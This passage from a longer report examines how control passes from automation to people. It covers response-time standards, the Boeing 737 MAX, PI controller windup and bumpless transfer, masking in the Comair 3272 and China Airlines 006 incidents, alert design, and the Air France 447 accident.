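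In the United States, the main source is a standard from a professional body, the American Nuclear Society. The 1994 edition set minimum times that a plant's design had to provide before its safety analysis could count on an operator's action. The society warned against treating these minimums as the times operators actually take. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers methods for calculating and validating the time for each action. The society reaffirmed it in October 2024, according to its *LLWRCC Org Chart*.

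The American criteria initially had little evidence behind them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Item B-17* traces the search for a time criterion to 1978, when the commission recognised that existing reactors relied on operators to respond to some faults. An early report in the NRC's files notes that the people drafting the standard knew they lacked adequate data but thought designers needed some guideline. In 1995, according to a later letter to the NRC, the commission's advisory committee opposed relying on the standard's 1994 edition because its technical basis was not available for review.

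NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) shows what a regulator looks for when an owner proposes a shorter time, in this case at the Salem nuclear plant. After a leak of reactor coolant, emergency pumps first draw water from a storage tank. Before the tank runs out, operators have to switch the pumps to water recirculating inside the plant, which at Salem took more than ten manual actions. In 1996 the owner revised the procedure, assuming that operators would have 11.3 minutes to make the switch after a small leak.

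The NRC found that the owner had not justified this. In the worst case, a valve would fail to close automatically, giving the operators extra work. The plant's simulator could not reproduce that failure, so the crews had shown only that they could manage the easier version. The owner's analysis also left out the time operators might lose making and correcting a mistake. When the NRC reviews such proposals, it considers the route an operator has to walk, the heat or radiation along the way, the instruments, the training and the time needed to recover from an error. The 1984 edition of the standard, which the NRC quotes, also requires that no single wrong manipulation by an operator take the plant past its design limits.

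Chemical plants use a different method, which estimates how much each safeguard reduces the risk of an accident. An independent protection layer is a safeguard that works even if the others fail, and an operator who responds to an alarm can count as one. For an action taken from the control room, plants typically require at least 10 to 15 minutes between the alarm and the point of no return, according to The Petro Solutions' *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, a trade guide. The operator must also be present whenever the fault could occur, which rules out someone who may be outside unloading a tanker.

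Engineers usually assume that an operator's response to an alarm will work nine times in ten. Logerot, in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, questions whether plants do enough to justify that figure. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, treats an alarm that reduces risk by more than a factor of 10 as a full safety system, which must meet a stricter standard. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) found that some companies gave alarms no credit for reducing risk, while others credited them with reducing it by a factor of up to 100.

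A good reason to keep a person in this role is that an operator can recognise a false alarm and spare the plant a needless shutdown, as *Human IPLs and HEP IPLs* (2026), a conference paper, points out. However, Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011) observes that operators are almost always doing other tasks when an alarm goes off, and that nobody can predict the state of the rest of the process. A response time measured in a quiet drill will therefore be too short.

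The allowances run from no time at all to half an hour:

| Handover | Time allowed | What happens in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3 car | Normally at least 10 seconds before the car starts to stop itself | The automation keeps driving |
| Airliner in climb, cruise or descent, sudden failure | Normally at least 1 second to recognise it, then 3 to react | The aircraft moves off course |
| Airliner on approach, sudden failure | Normally at least 1 second to recognise it, then 1 to react, or none just before landing | The aircraft moves off course |
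| Nuclear plant (UK) | About 30 minutes | Automatic safety systems protect the plant |
| Chemical plant alarm | Typically at least 10 to 15 minutes | The fault keeps developing |

These numbers measure different things, so they cannot be compared as estimates of how fast people respond. The British nuclear figure is a requirement on the machinery, which must manage for half an hour without human help. The car's 10 seconds are similar, since the automation must keep driving. Only the aviation figures represent a human delay during which nothing is properly in control. Anyone who borrows one of these allowances also needs to reproduce what happens in the meantime, because a 10-second wait is very different if the car has stopped steering itself. Trading is missing from the table because firms and exchanges rely on automatic limits and pauses instead.

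### The pilot response that Boeing assumed

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-documented case of a failed assumption about how pilots would respond. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was an automatic function that worked while the pilots were flying by hand. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail, to push the nose down. If the pilots corrected this and the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again 5 seconds later. A faulty sensor could therefore set off a long series of nose-down movements. The pilots received no request to take over. They had to work out that an automatic function was counteracting their inputs and switch it off, so the case is closer to a silent failure than to a take-over request.

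*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, sets out what Boeing assumed when it assessed this hazard. Boeing expected pilots to readily recognise the unwanted movement and to be able to counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would act immediately to relieve the force on the control column and would carry out the emergency procedure they had memorised, which included cutting electrical power to the stabiliser. Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance, which referred to "immediate action" by the pilot.

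On this basis Boeing rated the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating determined how strict the system's safety requirements were, so an optimistic view of the pilots led directly to a less demanding design.

Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator, but the testers only moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have, without simulating the faulty sensor. In a real aircraft the same sensor fault also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The airline crews therefore had to recognise several problems at once, instead of the single one tested in the simulator.

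Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. The crews' recorded responses were not especially slow. On the Ethiopian flight, the first nose-down movement by MCAS lasted 9 seconds, and the captain began to counter it about 3 seconds after it ended. The crew later appear to have cut the power to the stabiliser, as the procedure required, but the aircraft was still out of balance and they had to keep pulling on the column. Recorder data suggest the power was back on about half a minute before impact, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times in 6 minutes. The crew countered every movement until the last few, which they only partly corrected. They did not identify the cause.

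A different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft on its previous flight. They also countered several movements before the captain noticed the pattern and cut the power. The captain restored it, saw the problem return, cut it again and flew on to the destination. Boeing would have learned little about whether the crew would survive by timing the first corrective action on any of these flights, because survival depended on how long they took to find the right procedure among several that seemed to apply.

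The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots, and made seven recommendations to the FAA. It said that Boeing should reassess the 737 MAX with every alert that could accompany such a failure, and that other manufacturers should do the same for their airliners. It also said that the FAA should notify foreign regulators, develop proper methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and write those methods into its rules. The FAA should then set standards for systems that help crews identify the most urgent action, and require their use. Announcing the recommendations, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that the pilots had not responded as the manufacturer and the regulator expected.

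The findings relied on preliminary accident reports, and the NTSB did not set out to judge the pilots, but its criticism of the method does not depend on those details. A joint FAA-industry study had already found in 2002 that nobody had a satisfactory way to estimate how likely pilots were to make errors with a particular design.

### From an average to a time budget

A designer who has measured response times still has to decide how many of the slow responses to allow for. Suppose that the mean take-over time is 2.72 seconds, the figure from the driving meta-analysis, and that times follow a lognormal distribution. This means that the logarithms of the times form a bell curve, so the times themselves have the long tail of slow responses that researchers observe. Suppose also that the standard deviation of the logarithms, σ, is 0.5. The median is then

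median = mean × e^(−σ²/2) = 2.72 × e^(−0.125) ≈ 2.4 seconds

and the time by which a given share of people have responded is

time = median × e^(σz)

where *z* is the corresponding point on a standard bell curve, 1.645 for 95% of people and 2.326 for 99%. Different budgets then have these results:

| Time budget (seconds) | Share of people who have not yet responded |
|---|---|
| 2.7 (the mean) | 40% |
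| 4.0 | 15% |
| 5.5 | 5% |
| 7.7 | 1% |
| 10.0 | 0.2% |

A budget equal to the mean fails two people in five. Allowing for 99 people in 100 takes nearly three times as long.

The value of σ is an assumption, but a reasonable one, because it makes the mean 13% higher than the median, close to the 12% gap in the meta-analysis. The estimate for the slowest responses depends heavily on σ. For the same mean, the 99th percentile is 6.4 seconds if σ is 0.4 and 10.8 seconds if it is 0.7. Small experiments can't establish how long the slowest responses take, because a study of 36 people has about a 70% chance of including nobody from the slowest 1%. The mean combines studies with very different tasks and warnings, so a designer should replace both the mean and σ with measurements from the actual system and its users.

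Even a reliable 99th percentile covers only the time to the first deliberate action. The person still has to complete the manoeuvre, so Liang and colleagues define the time budget as the predicted take-over time plus a buffer. They compared the recommended budgets and take-over times from ten experiments, and found an average buffer of 6 seconds on top of an average take-over time of 2.65 seconds. One study in their review tried buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, and 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below the researchers' limit.

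With a 4-second buffer, the example gives 7.7 + 4 = 11.7 seconds. Adding the 6-second average instead would be a mistake, because that figure is the gap above an average driver's time and so already includes some allowance for slow drivers. Outside driving, the buffer also has to cover the time the process takes to respond. For example, pressure may take minutes to fall after an operator closes a valve.

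In the example, the person can see what is wrong, as a driver can see a crashed car. If they have to work it out, the budget also has to include time for diagnosis. Suppose 99% of operators in trials identify a certain fault within 20 seconds of their first action. The budget becomes 7.7 + 20 + 4, or about 32 seconds, and the reaction time that most experiments measure is less than a quarter of it. Adding up the slowest times for each stage usually gives more time than necessary, because the people who are slow to react are not always the ones who are slow to diagnose. It is better to time the whole sequence, from the alarm to the correct action, with all the alerts that would sound in a real handover.

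Liang and colleagues would adjust the time budget to each driver. The car would predict the take-over time from the traffic and the driver's hands and gaze, and would alert slower drivers earlier. This could help when the car can detect its limit well in advance. It can't provide an earlier warning when a sensor fails without notice, and a wrong prediction would do the most harm if it underestimated the time a slow driver needed.

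How many late responses a designer can accept depends on what the system does when nobody takes over in time. If a system hands over control 1,000 times a day and the time allowed is enough for 99% of people, about ten handovers a day will be late. If the system is a car that then stops itself, most of these will end with the car standing in a lane, but with no fallback, each could end in an accident. Chemical plants face a similar calculation, because an alarm response that counts as 90% reliable can fail only one time in ten for any reason. If 10% of operators respond too late, that uses up the whole allowance and leaves none for broken sensors or wrong diagnoses.

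## Passing on the controls without a hidden imbalance

A person who has plenty of time to take over can still receive the controls in a bad state. A valve or control surface may jump at the switch, or the person may find out only later that the automation was already using nearly all its available control to counter a disturbance. Process engineers have standard remedies for the jump. A hidden disturbance is harder to deal with, and one contributed to the crash of a Comair airliner in 1997. The controllers and autopilots discussed here all follow fixed rules.

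### The proportional-integral controller

Most industrial loops use a proportional-integral (PI) controller or a close relative. Take a tank heated by steam, where the controller sets how far the steam valve opens, from 0 to 100%. The error, *e*, is the target temperature minus the measured temperature. The controller calculates the valve opening, *u*, as

*u* = *K* × *e* + (*K*/*T*) × ∫ *e* d*t*

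where *K* is the gain and *T* is the integral time. The proportional part, *K* × *e*, depends only on the present error. The rest, which engineers call the integrator, adds up past errors and keeps changing until the error is zero. With a gain of 2% per degree and an integral time of 60 seconds, a steady error of 5 degrees adds 10% through the proportional part at once, and another 10% through the integrator every minute.

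The tank's controller needs an integrator because the tank loses heat even at the right temperature. When the error is zero, the proportional part is zero too, and the integrator alone holds the valve open. Its value reflects how much steam the tank has needed lately. If that value is wrong when control is handed over, the valve will move to the wrong place.

### Windup

Suppose the steam pressure drops and the tank stays 5 degrees too cold. The proportional part supplies 10% of the valve opening, so the valve is fully open once the integrator reaches 90%. The integrator keeps growing anyway, which is called integrator windup, and seven minutes later it has reached 160%.

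The steam pressure then recovers and the tank quickly heats to 5 degrees above the target. The error is now −5, so the controller calculates

*u* = 2 × (−5) + 160 = 150%

and the valve stays wide open although the tank is too hot. It will start to close only when the calculated opening falls to 100%, which means that the integrator has to come down from 160% to 110%. At 10% a minute, that takes 300 seconds. In a real tank the delay would be somewhat shorter, but only because the tank would keep getting hotter and the error would grow.

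Back-calculation removes the delay by working out the integrator from the valve's actual opening:

integrator = actual opening − *K* × *e* = 100 − 2 × (−5) = 110%

The calculated opening is now exactly 100%, so the valve starts to close at once. If the controller had back-calculated all along, the integrator would never have reached 160%.

*Integral Windup and Bumpless Transfer*, an online tutorial that simulates a small laboratory heater, gets the same result by having the controller calculate only the change from the last opening and keep the total between 0 and 100%. It also recommends measuring the valve's actual position, because the stem can stick or somebody can move the valve by hand, and then the actual opening differs from the one the controller calculated.

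### Switching in both directions

The same calculation allows a switch from manual to automatic control without a jump. Suppose an operator is holding the valve at 40% by hand, the tank is 3 degrees too cold, and the integrator still stands at 70% from an earlier period of automatic control. Switching to automatic would suddenly open the valve to 76%. For a bumpless transfer, the integrator has to track the manual setting. McMillan's *What Is the Definition of PID Bumpless Transfer?* gives the formula for the integrator as the manual output minus the gain times the error, which here is 40 − 6 = 34%. Automatic control then starts with the valve at 40% and at first opens it by a further 6% a minute.

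When control switches from automatic to manual, the manual setting has to follow the automatic one beforehand so that the valve stays put until the operator moves it. On a control-room screen, software can copy the last value. But a lever or dial has a physical position, so a motor or the operator has to line it up with the valve before the switch.

Engineers use "bumpless" in different ways. Brian Hrankowsky, whose question McMillan was answering, estimated that 99% of usage in his plants includes moving the target to match the current temperature when automatic control starts. Cruise control does this when a driver presses the set button. In the other 1%, the target stays where it is and the controller works towards it from the present valve opening. McMillan considers a smooth output essential for every loop and a moving target optional. The difference matters to whoever makes the switch,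 because in the example a moving target would leave the tank 3 degrees too cold until somebody raised the target again.

### Masking

Bumpless transfer keeps the signal from jumping, but it does nothing about the state of the process. Suppose more and more cold liquid flows into the tank. The controller opens the steam valve to compensate, and the temperature stays on target. If the operator takes over when the valve is 98% open, the valve doesn't move and the temperature looks normal, but the valve can open only another 2%. The controller also no longer compensates, so the temperature will start to fall as soon as the cold flow increases again.

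In masking, automation corrects a growing disturbance so well that the person does not see it until the automation can no longer compensate. Bainbridge had noticed this in process plants. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, describe it in airliners, drawing on their studies of how pilots work with cockpit automation. Because the automation compensates silently, the crew may learn of the trouble only when the automation is close to its limit. They then take over too late or unprepared, and the aircraft may swing well away from its intended path. Woods and Sarter call this a bumpy transfer of control, and give engine trouble and uneven lift caused by ice as examples.

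They compare the autopilot with a good human crew. A pilot who found the aircraft getting harder to hold would mention it, or a colleague would see the effort and ask. With an autopilot, the only sign may be a slowly turning control wheel.

### Comair flight 3272

On 9 January 1997, Comair flight 3272 crashed near Monroe, Michigan, on its way into Detroit, killing all 29 people on board. NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998) reconstructs what happened from the flight recorders. The autopilot was flying the aircraft, a twin-engine Embraer EMB-120 turboprop, down through cloud.

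The crew had turned on the propeller and windshield heating but probably had not used the rubber boots along the front edges of the wings, which inflate to break off ice. Comair told its pilots to wait until the ice was a quarter to half an inch thick, because many in the industry feared that ice would otherwise form a shell around the inflated boot. Since April 1996, Embraer had advised using the boots at the first sign of ice, but only two of the seven US operators of the aircraft had adopted the change.

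The ice on flight 3272 was probably thin, as rough as sandpaper and hard to see. According to NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1998), a letter to NASA about the crash, it began to degrade the aircraft's performance 4½ to 5 minutes before the autopilot disengaged. The crew did not mention ice in that time. The decisive changes came in the last 25 seconds:

| Seconds before disengagement | What happened |
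|---|---|
| 25 | Air traffic control asks for a left turn. The aircraft is at about 166 knots and slowing to the 150 knots it has been assigned. |
| 16 | The autopilot levels off at 4,000 feet. |
| 14 | Speed falls through 155 knots and the left bank steepens past 20 degrees. The autopilot starts turning the control wheel to the right to resist the roll. |
| 9 | Speed drops below 150 knots and the pilots begin to add power. |
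| 3 | The captain points out the low speed, now 147 knots. The pilots add much more power, but the right engine delivers more than the left, which pushes the aircraft further into the roll. |
| 0 | The bank passes 45 degrees and the autopilot disengages, as its designers intended. |

At that moment the wheel was about 18 degrees to the right. Once the autopilot released it, the ailerons (the wing surfaces that control roll) moved rapidly the other way. In less than 2 seconds the wheel went to 19 degrees left and the bank increased from 45 to about 140 degrees, nearly upside down. The pilots responded within a second but never regained control. The cockpit recording ended 16 seconds after the disengagement.

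Engineers design control loops to prevent bumps like the jump in the wheel. But even if the wheel had stayed where it was, the pilots would have taken over a slow, icy aircraft that was rolling left despite a substantial input to the right.

The pilots had some chance to anticipate this, since the control wheel was turning right while the aircraft banked left. However, the wheel moved no more than 10 degrees, and the bank stayed below 30 degrees, until about 8 seconds before the end. By then the pilots were dealing with the low speed. The stall warning came too late because its designers had set it for a wing without ice. It shook the control column when the wing met the air at an angle of 10 degrees, well below the 18 degrees at which an ice-free wing stalls. In wind tunnel tests, a wing section with thin, rough ice and a small ridge could stall at 5 or 6 degrees.

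The NTSB concluded that pilots flying by hand would probably have felt the growing force on the wheel and sped up or taken other action. Simulator tests indicated that pilots could have kept control by lowering the nose at almost any point until the autopilot disengaged. The investigators also compared the crash with a later incident on Westair flight 7233, in the same type of aircraft. That crew felt a shudder, disengaged the autopilot themselves and recovered after several rolls and a 600-foot deviation from their assigned altitude. The comparison suggests that hand flying helped, but the Westair pilots said they had also been using the de-icing boots, so hand flying may not fully explain the different outcome.

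Masking was only one factor in this accident. The NTSB identified the probable cause as the FAA's failure to set adequate standards for flight in ice, ensure that airlines adopted the new boot procedure, and require adequate minimum speeds. It also criticised Comair's unclear guidance on speeds and the crew's decision to fly so slowly in icing conditions without extending the flaps.

Two of the NTSB's recommendations dealt directly with masking. One was that turboprop crews should disengage the autopilot whenever they turn on the anti-ice systems. This lets them feel the ice, but it also adds work on approach, when they are already busy. The other was an audible alert whenever the aircraft banks or pitches further than the autopilot would ever command. Flight 3272's autopilot normally commanded up to 25 degrees of bank, give or take 2.5. An alert at 27.5 degrees would have sounded between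 8 and 14 seconds before the autopilot disengaged. The aircraft's existing bank warning was set at 50 degrees and sounded 5 seconds after it disengaged.

*Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (Eriksson, 2017) uses the accident, along with Air France 447, as a case study in how an automated car should communicate with its driver.

### China Airlines flight 006

On flight 3272 the automation disengaged by itself. A pilot who disengages it deliberately can still be surprised, as happened to the crew of a China Airlines Boeing 747SP flying from Taipei to Los Angeles in February 1985. According to NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the outer engine on the right wing lost power at 41,000 feet, and the other three engines then tended to turn the aircraft to the right. A pilot would normally correct this with the rudder, but the autopilot could use only the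 ailerons and spoilers, the panels on top of the wings.

The crew tried to restart the engine without descending first, although 30,000 feet was the maximum altitude for a restart. The aircraft kept losing speed. To lower the nose faster, the captain disengaged the autopilot, and the aircraft yawed and rolled further to the right. It then entered cloud, where the crew lost track of which way up they were and believed their attitude displays had failed.

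The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, once he could see the horizon. The crew then reported that they were at 9,000 feet, less than three minutes after the first officer had asked for a lower altitude. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured, and the aircraft had major structural damage.

The NTSB blamed the captain's preoccupation with the engine and failure to monitor the flight instruments, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. That may be a fair account of events, but it is of limited use to a designer. The captain disengaged the autopilot deliberately and for a good reason. At that moment he needed a clear indication that the aircraft was out of balance and of which way it would go when the autopilot stopped holding it.

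### An alert before the limit

An alert can warn people while the automation still has some control in reserve. The FAA's *Improving Flightcrew Awareness during Autopilot Operation*, a policy first proposed in 1999, calls for such alerts. Until then, the FAA had approved autopilots on the assumption that crews would notice trouble through their training, a failure alert, or the feel and sound of the aircraft. In the policy, the FAA concedes that recent accidents had shown that assumption to be unreliable. It describes how ice can build up imperceptibly until the autopilot has no control left and disengages, leaving the pilots with an aircraft out of trim and close to a stall.

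The time an alert provides depends on how fast the disturbance grows:

warning time = (limit − alert level) / rate of growth

If a disturbance needs 1% more control each minute and the autopilot can apply 20%, the autopilot reaches its limit after 20 minutes. An alert at 15% gives the crew five minutes, while an alert at the limit gives them none. A designer who knows how long people need can turn the formula round to find where the alert should be. For a crew that needs two minutes, the results are:

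| Extra control needed each minute | Warning from an alert at 15% | Alert level that gives two minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 minutes | 18% |
| 2% | 2 minutes 30 seconds | 16% |
| 4% | 1 minute 15 seconds | 12% |
| 8% | 38 seconds | 4% |

A fixed alert level is therefore much better at catching slow disturbances than fast ones. The system could instead estimate the time left from the current rate of growth and alert the crew when that time falls below what they need, although a gust can distort the estimate.

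What an alert measures also matters. On flight 3272, an alert at 10 degrees of wheel movement would have given the pilots only about 8 seconds of warning, although the ice had been adding drag for more than four minutes. An alert that compared the aircraft's speed and power with those of a clean aircraft might have sounded much earlier. The NTSB identified the drag afterwards from recorded data, but doing so reliably in flight would be harder.

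In a plant, an alert on how far a valve is open can also reveal some sensor faults. In *Averting dangers of automated controls*, Lieberman recalls finding a refinery tower in Texas in 1975 at 450 pounds per square inch. Its normal pressure was 290, and its designers had allowed for 360. A chemical had plugged both the relief valve and the single connection that supplied readings to the controller and the high-pressure alarm. Lieberman discovered the problem from a separate gauge, switched the steam supply to manual and moved the alarm to its own connection. When a blocked sensor reads slightly too low, the controller keeps adding steam, so an alert on the steam valve could sound even though the pressure reading looks harmless.

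### Nuisance alarms

An earlier alert will also sound more often when nothing is wrong. Suppose the control an autopilot needs in ordinary turbulence follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 5%. It will exceed 15% in one direction or the other for about 10 seconds an hour. If the designer lowers the alert threshold from 15% to 10%, the time spent beyond it rises to nearly 3 minutes an hour. Crews who hear an alert that often will probably start to ignore it, and in a plant with hundreds of loops such alerts could add to an alarm flood.

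Manufacturers and others raised this objection when the FAA proposed its policy. Several pointed out that some of the listed conditions occur in normal flight, so useful alerts would be hard to provide without frequent false ones. They also worried that a faulty autopilot would have to stay engaged just to give the crew some warning. One argued that pilots would come to depend on the alerts and monitor less. The FAA agreed that the alerts needed careful design, and said that an autopilot should still disengage without a prior alert if a fault requires it to disengage immediately. It rejected the argument about dependence, comparing the new alerts with existing ones that warn of high ground or engine failure. The comparison is reasonable, but the FAA offered no measurements of how pilots' monitoring changes.

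Some nuisance alarms are easy to remove because gusts, unlike ice, are brief. Ignoring any demand that lasts less than 30 seconds removes most of the alarms caused by turbulence, but it delays the warning by the same amount. That delay hardly matters when the crew has five minutes, but it uses up most of the 38 seconds available in the fastest case in the table.

Another approach is to make the alert stronger as the margin shrinks. Woods and Sarter recommend this because a single threshold is often too early or too late. A sound every time the autopilot adjusts the trim, for example, would alert pilots far too often. European certification rules already provide suitable levels. EASA's *CS 25.1321 Arrangement and visibility* distinguishes advisories, which may need a response later, from cautions, which need immediate attention and a later response, and warnings, which need immediate attention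 and an immediate response. In the example, a steady demand of 10% could trigger an advisory on the display, and 15% could trigger a caution with a sound.

Woods and Sarter warn against adding such alerts one at a time after each accident, because every new sound competes with the existing ones. They want designers to try prototypes with crews in realistic situations, including when other alerts are sounding. Before those trials, designers can run the proposed alert on recordings of normal operation to count how often it would have sounded, and on recordings of past failures to see how much warning it would have given.

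## Telling the person what has been handed over

Someone who receives the controls in good time and in good order still has to find out what has gone wrong and how the system will now respond. Displays and alarms have to supply that information, sometimes from the same sensors that have just failed. The pilots of Air France flight 447 took over an aircraft that was almost level, with both engines working, and lost control of it within a minute. The aircraft and plant automation discussed in this section follows fixed rules.

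### Air France flight 447

The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on the night of 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. The fullest account of the accident is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigators, who waited 23 months for the flight recorders to be recovered from the sea bed. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit, and the less experienced of the two was flying.

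The aircraft measured its speed with three Pitot probes, heated tubes that face the oncoming air. Computers calculate the speed from the difference between the pressure in each tube and the pressure of the surrounding air. Ice crystals probably collected in the tubes faster than the heaters could clear them. The pressure in the tubes dropped, so the calculated speed dropped too, although the aircraft had not slowed down. The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05.

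| Seconds after disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | An alarm sounds and the flight controls switch to a mode with fewer protections. The aircraft rolls right. The pilot flying takes control, over-corrects the roll and pulls the nose up. |
| 3 | The automatic thrust control disconnects. |
| 5 to 8 | The stall warning sounds twice, for less than a second each time. |
| 11 | The other copilot says "we've lost the speeds" and starts reading out failure messages. |
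| 31 | The left speed display recovers. The aircraft has climbed to about 37,000 feet and lost some 50 knots. |
| 46 | The stall warning starts again and continues for 54 seconds. The pilot flying selects full thrust and keeps pulling the nose up. |
| 97 | The captain returns. The aircraft has peaked near 38,000 feet and is now falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. Within seconds the speed readings fail again and the stall warning stops. |
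| 263 | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board. |

The investigators' simulation showed that if the pilot had left the stick alone, the aircraft would have rolled gradually but stayed close to its original height. Instead, it lost speed as it climbed. If thrust and drag cancel out, an aircraft with a true speed *v* that climbs a height *h* slows to √(*v*² − 2*gh*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. An aircraft flying at 460 knots therefore loses about 80 knots in a climb of 3,000 feet.

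The BEA could not establish why the pilot kept pulling up. One possible reason is that the iced probes also lowered the displayed altitude. The computers use the speed to correct their reading of the outside air pressure, so a false drop from Mach 0.8 to Mach 0.3 takes about 300 feet off the displayed altitude. The pilot may have been trying to regain height that the aircraft had never lost. Before the autopilot disconnected, he had also wanted to climb out of the cloud, and the sudden alarm probably startled him.

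The effect of the stick had changed too. Normally the A330's computers prevent a stall even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back, but they no longer did so in the reduced mode, called alternate law. In pitch the aircraft still held its path when the pilot let go of the stick, but in roll the stick now moved the control surfaces directly. The pilot therefore needed to make moderate corrections in roll and hardly any in pitch, but he made large ones in both. On a conventional aircraft he would also have had to pull harder as the speed fell. The A330 needed no extra pull, so he could not feel through the stick that a stall was close. Meanwhile the automatic trim moved the stabiliser from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up, where it stayed until the end of the flight.

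### A stall warning that depended on speed

A wing's angle of attack is the angle at which it meets the air. If that angle is too steep, the wing stalls and loses lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The A330's stall warning sounds when the angle of attack passes a threshold, which is lower at high speed. In normal cruise, the angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below that threshold.

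False speed readings stopped this warning in two ways. In the first 15 seconds they made the aircraft appear to be flying slowly, so the computers raised the threshold to about 10 degrees, well above the actual angle. The second of the two short warnings should have lasted two seconds longer, and another should have followed. The crew heard only fragments, which they could easily dismiss as false.

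The other cause appeared once the aircraft had stalled. If all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle of attack as invalid and the warning stops. This rule prevents false warnings, because the sensors need a strong airflow to measure the angle reliably. But flight 447 was falling with an angle of attack of around 40 degrees, at which the probes measured almost no forward speed. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning restarted, and it stopped when he raised the nose again. BEA found that at least twice he appeared to respond to the restarted warning by pulling up.

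This probably did not decide the outcome. The investigators think it was already too late to recover when the captain came back, and the crew had earlier ignored 54 seconds of continuous warning. The logic is still dangerous because silence could mean either that the wing was flying normally or that the computers had no usable data. A separate indication that the warning is unavailable would remove the ambiguity. The system could also keep a stall warning going until valid data show that the stall has ended, unless the aircraft is on the ground. BEA recommended reviewing how the warning works at very low measured speeds but did not prescribe either solution.

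### Consequences without a cause

The flight-control computers had a monitoring function designed to detect several blocked probes, and it worked. But the crew's central failure display showed no message that the speed readings were unreliable. It listed the consequences instead, such as the loss of the autopilot, the automatic thrust control and some flight protections. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could have led the crew to think that flying too fast was the main danger.

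The crew had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, which tells pilots to switch off the remaining automatic guidance and set a known pitch and engine thrust. These settings keep the aircraft flying safely without any speed reading. Within 11 seconds both copilots had noticed a problem with the speed readings, but neither called for the procedure. They had practised it a few months earlier in a scenario with no failure messages, so the real event looked quite different.

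In trying to diagnose the failure, the other copilot also prolonged the false reading in front of the pilot flying. He switched the right-hand display to a different speed source just as the original source was about to recover. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning, and nobody cancelled it.

The flight director may have been the most misleading display. It consists of two bars on each pilot's main screen that show where to point the nose. The bars disappeared when the speeds disagreed and came back automatically each time two speeds agreed, which happened several times. Twenty-one seconds after the disconnection, they returned with a target climb of 6,000 feet a minute, roughly the rate the pilot's own inputs had already produced. Later the target was 1,400 feet a minute. The crew never mentioned these changes. Nobody knows whether the pilot followed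 the bars, but they were bright green and in the middle of the screen, and they contradicted the stall warning.

The BEA recommended that regulators consider a dedicated message for this kind of failure and a visual stall warning to accompany the audible one. It also wanted them to review whether the flight director should reappear without crew action, and to make it either disappear or give correct guidance during a stall warning.

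### Thirteen flights that ended safely

The investigators studied 13 earlier losses of reliable airspeed on A330s and the closely related A340. The autopilot disconnected in every case, and the stall warning sounded in nine. All 13 aircraft stayed within their safe limits, mostly because the pilots kept a normal cruising attitude or descended. But there was no sign that any crew had carried out the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and four had not identified the problem correctly. In a wider set of 17 reports, crews said the situation was hard to analyse, and many thought the stall warning made no sense.

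These flights show that the handover was survivable and that the crew of flight 447 was not the only one to be confused by it. Unlike the other crews, it made a long, steep climb.

A run of safe outcomes is also weaker evidence than it seems. Even if one in five such failures led to a crash, 13 in a row would pass without one about one time in 20 (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). The manufacturer, the airline and the authorities had considered the risk under control because a procedure existed and no aircraft had strayed far from its path, but they had not noticed that crews were not using the procedure. Anyone judging a handover from incident records should therefore check whether people did what the designer expected, as well as whether the incident ended safely.

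### Crew error, cockpit design and organisational limits

BEA describes the accident as a chain that starts with the blocked probes and continues with the pilot's inputs and the crew's failure to call for the procedure or diagnose the stall. It then looks for the reasons for the crew's behaviour in their training, the cockpit displays and the way the industry learned from incidents. The investigators say that a crew will respond as expected only if the signs of a failure are noticeable and believable, and lead quickly to the right procedure. The crew must also know the first actions well enough to start them without first understanding the failure, and nothing in the cockpit should prompt them to do something else. On flight 447 the disconnection alarm was noticeable, but it did not lead the crew to the procedure, and the flight director's indications prompted different actions.

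Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik (2017), in *Cognition, Technology, and Organizational Limits*, put more weight on the system around the pilots. They combined the voice recording, flight data, official analysis and a book by an A330 pilot into a single timeline of 118 rows, and marked each point where a person or a machine went beyond what it could handle. Like Bainbridge, they argue that automation deprives people of the practice they will need when it fails, here practice at flying near the aircraft's safe limits.

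Oliver and colleagues extend the argument to the designers. Air France captains had reported nine cases of unreliable airspeed on A330s and A340s between May 2008 and March 2009. By April 2009 the airline had decided to replace the probes with a more resistant type, and the first batch arrived six days before the accident. Until the new probes were fitted, everyone assumed that the old ones were safe enough if pilots followed the procedure. The researchers see this as a limit on what designers can foresee, since nobody had tested ice, displays and surprised pilots together.

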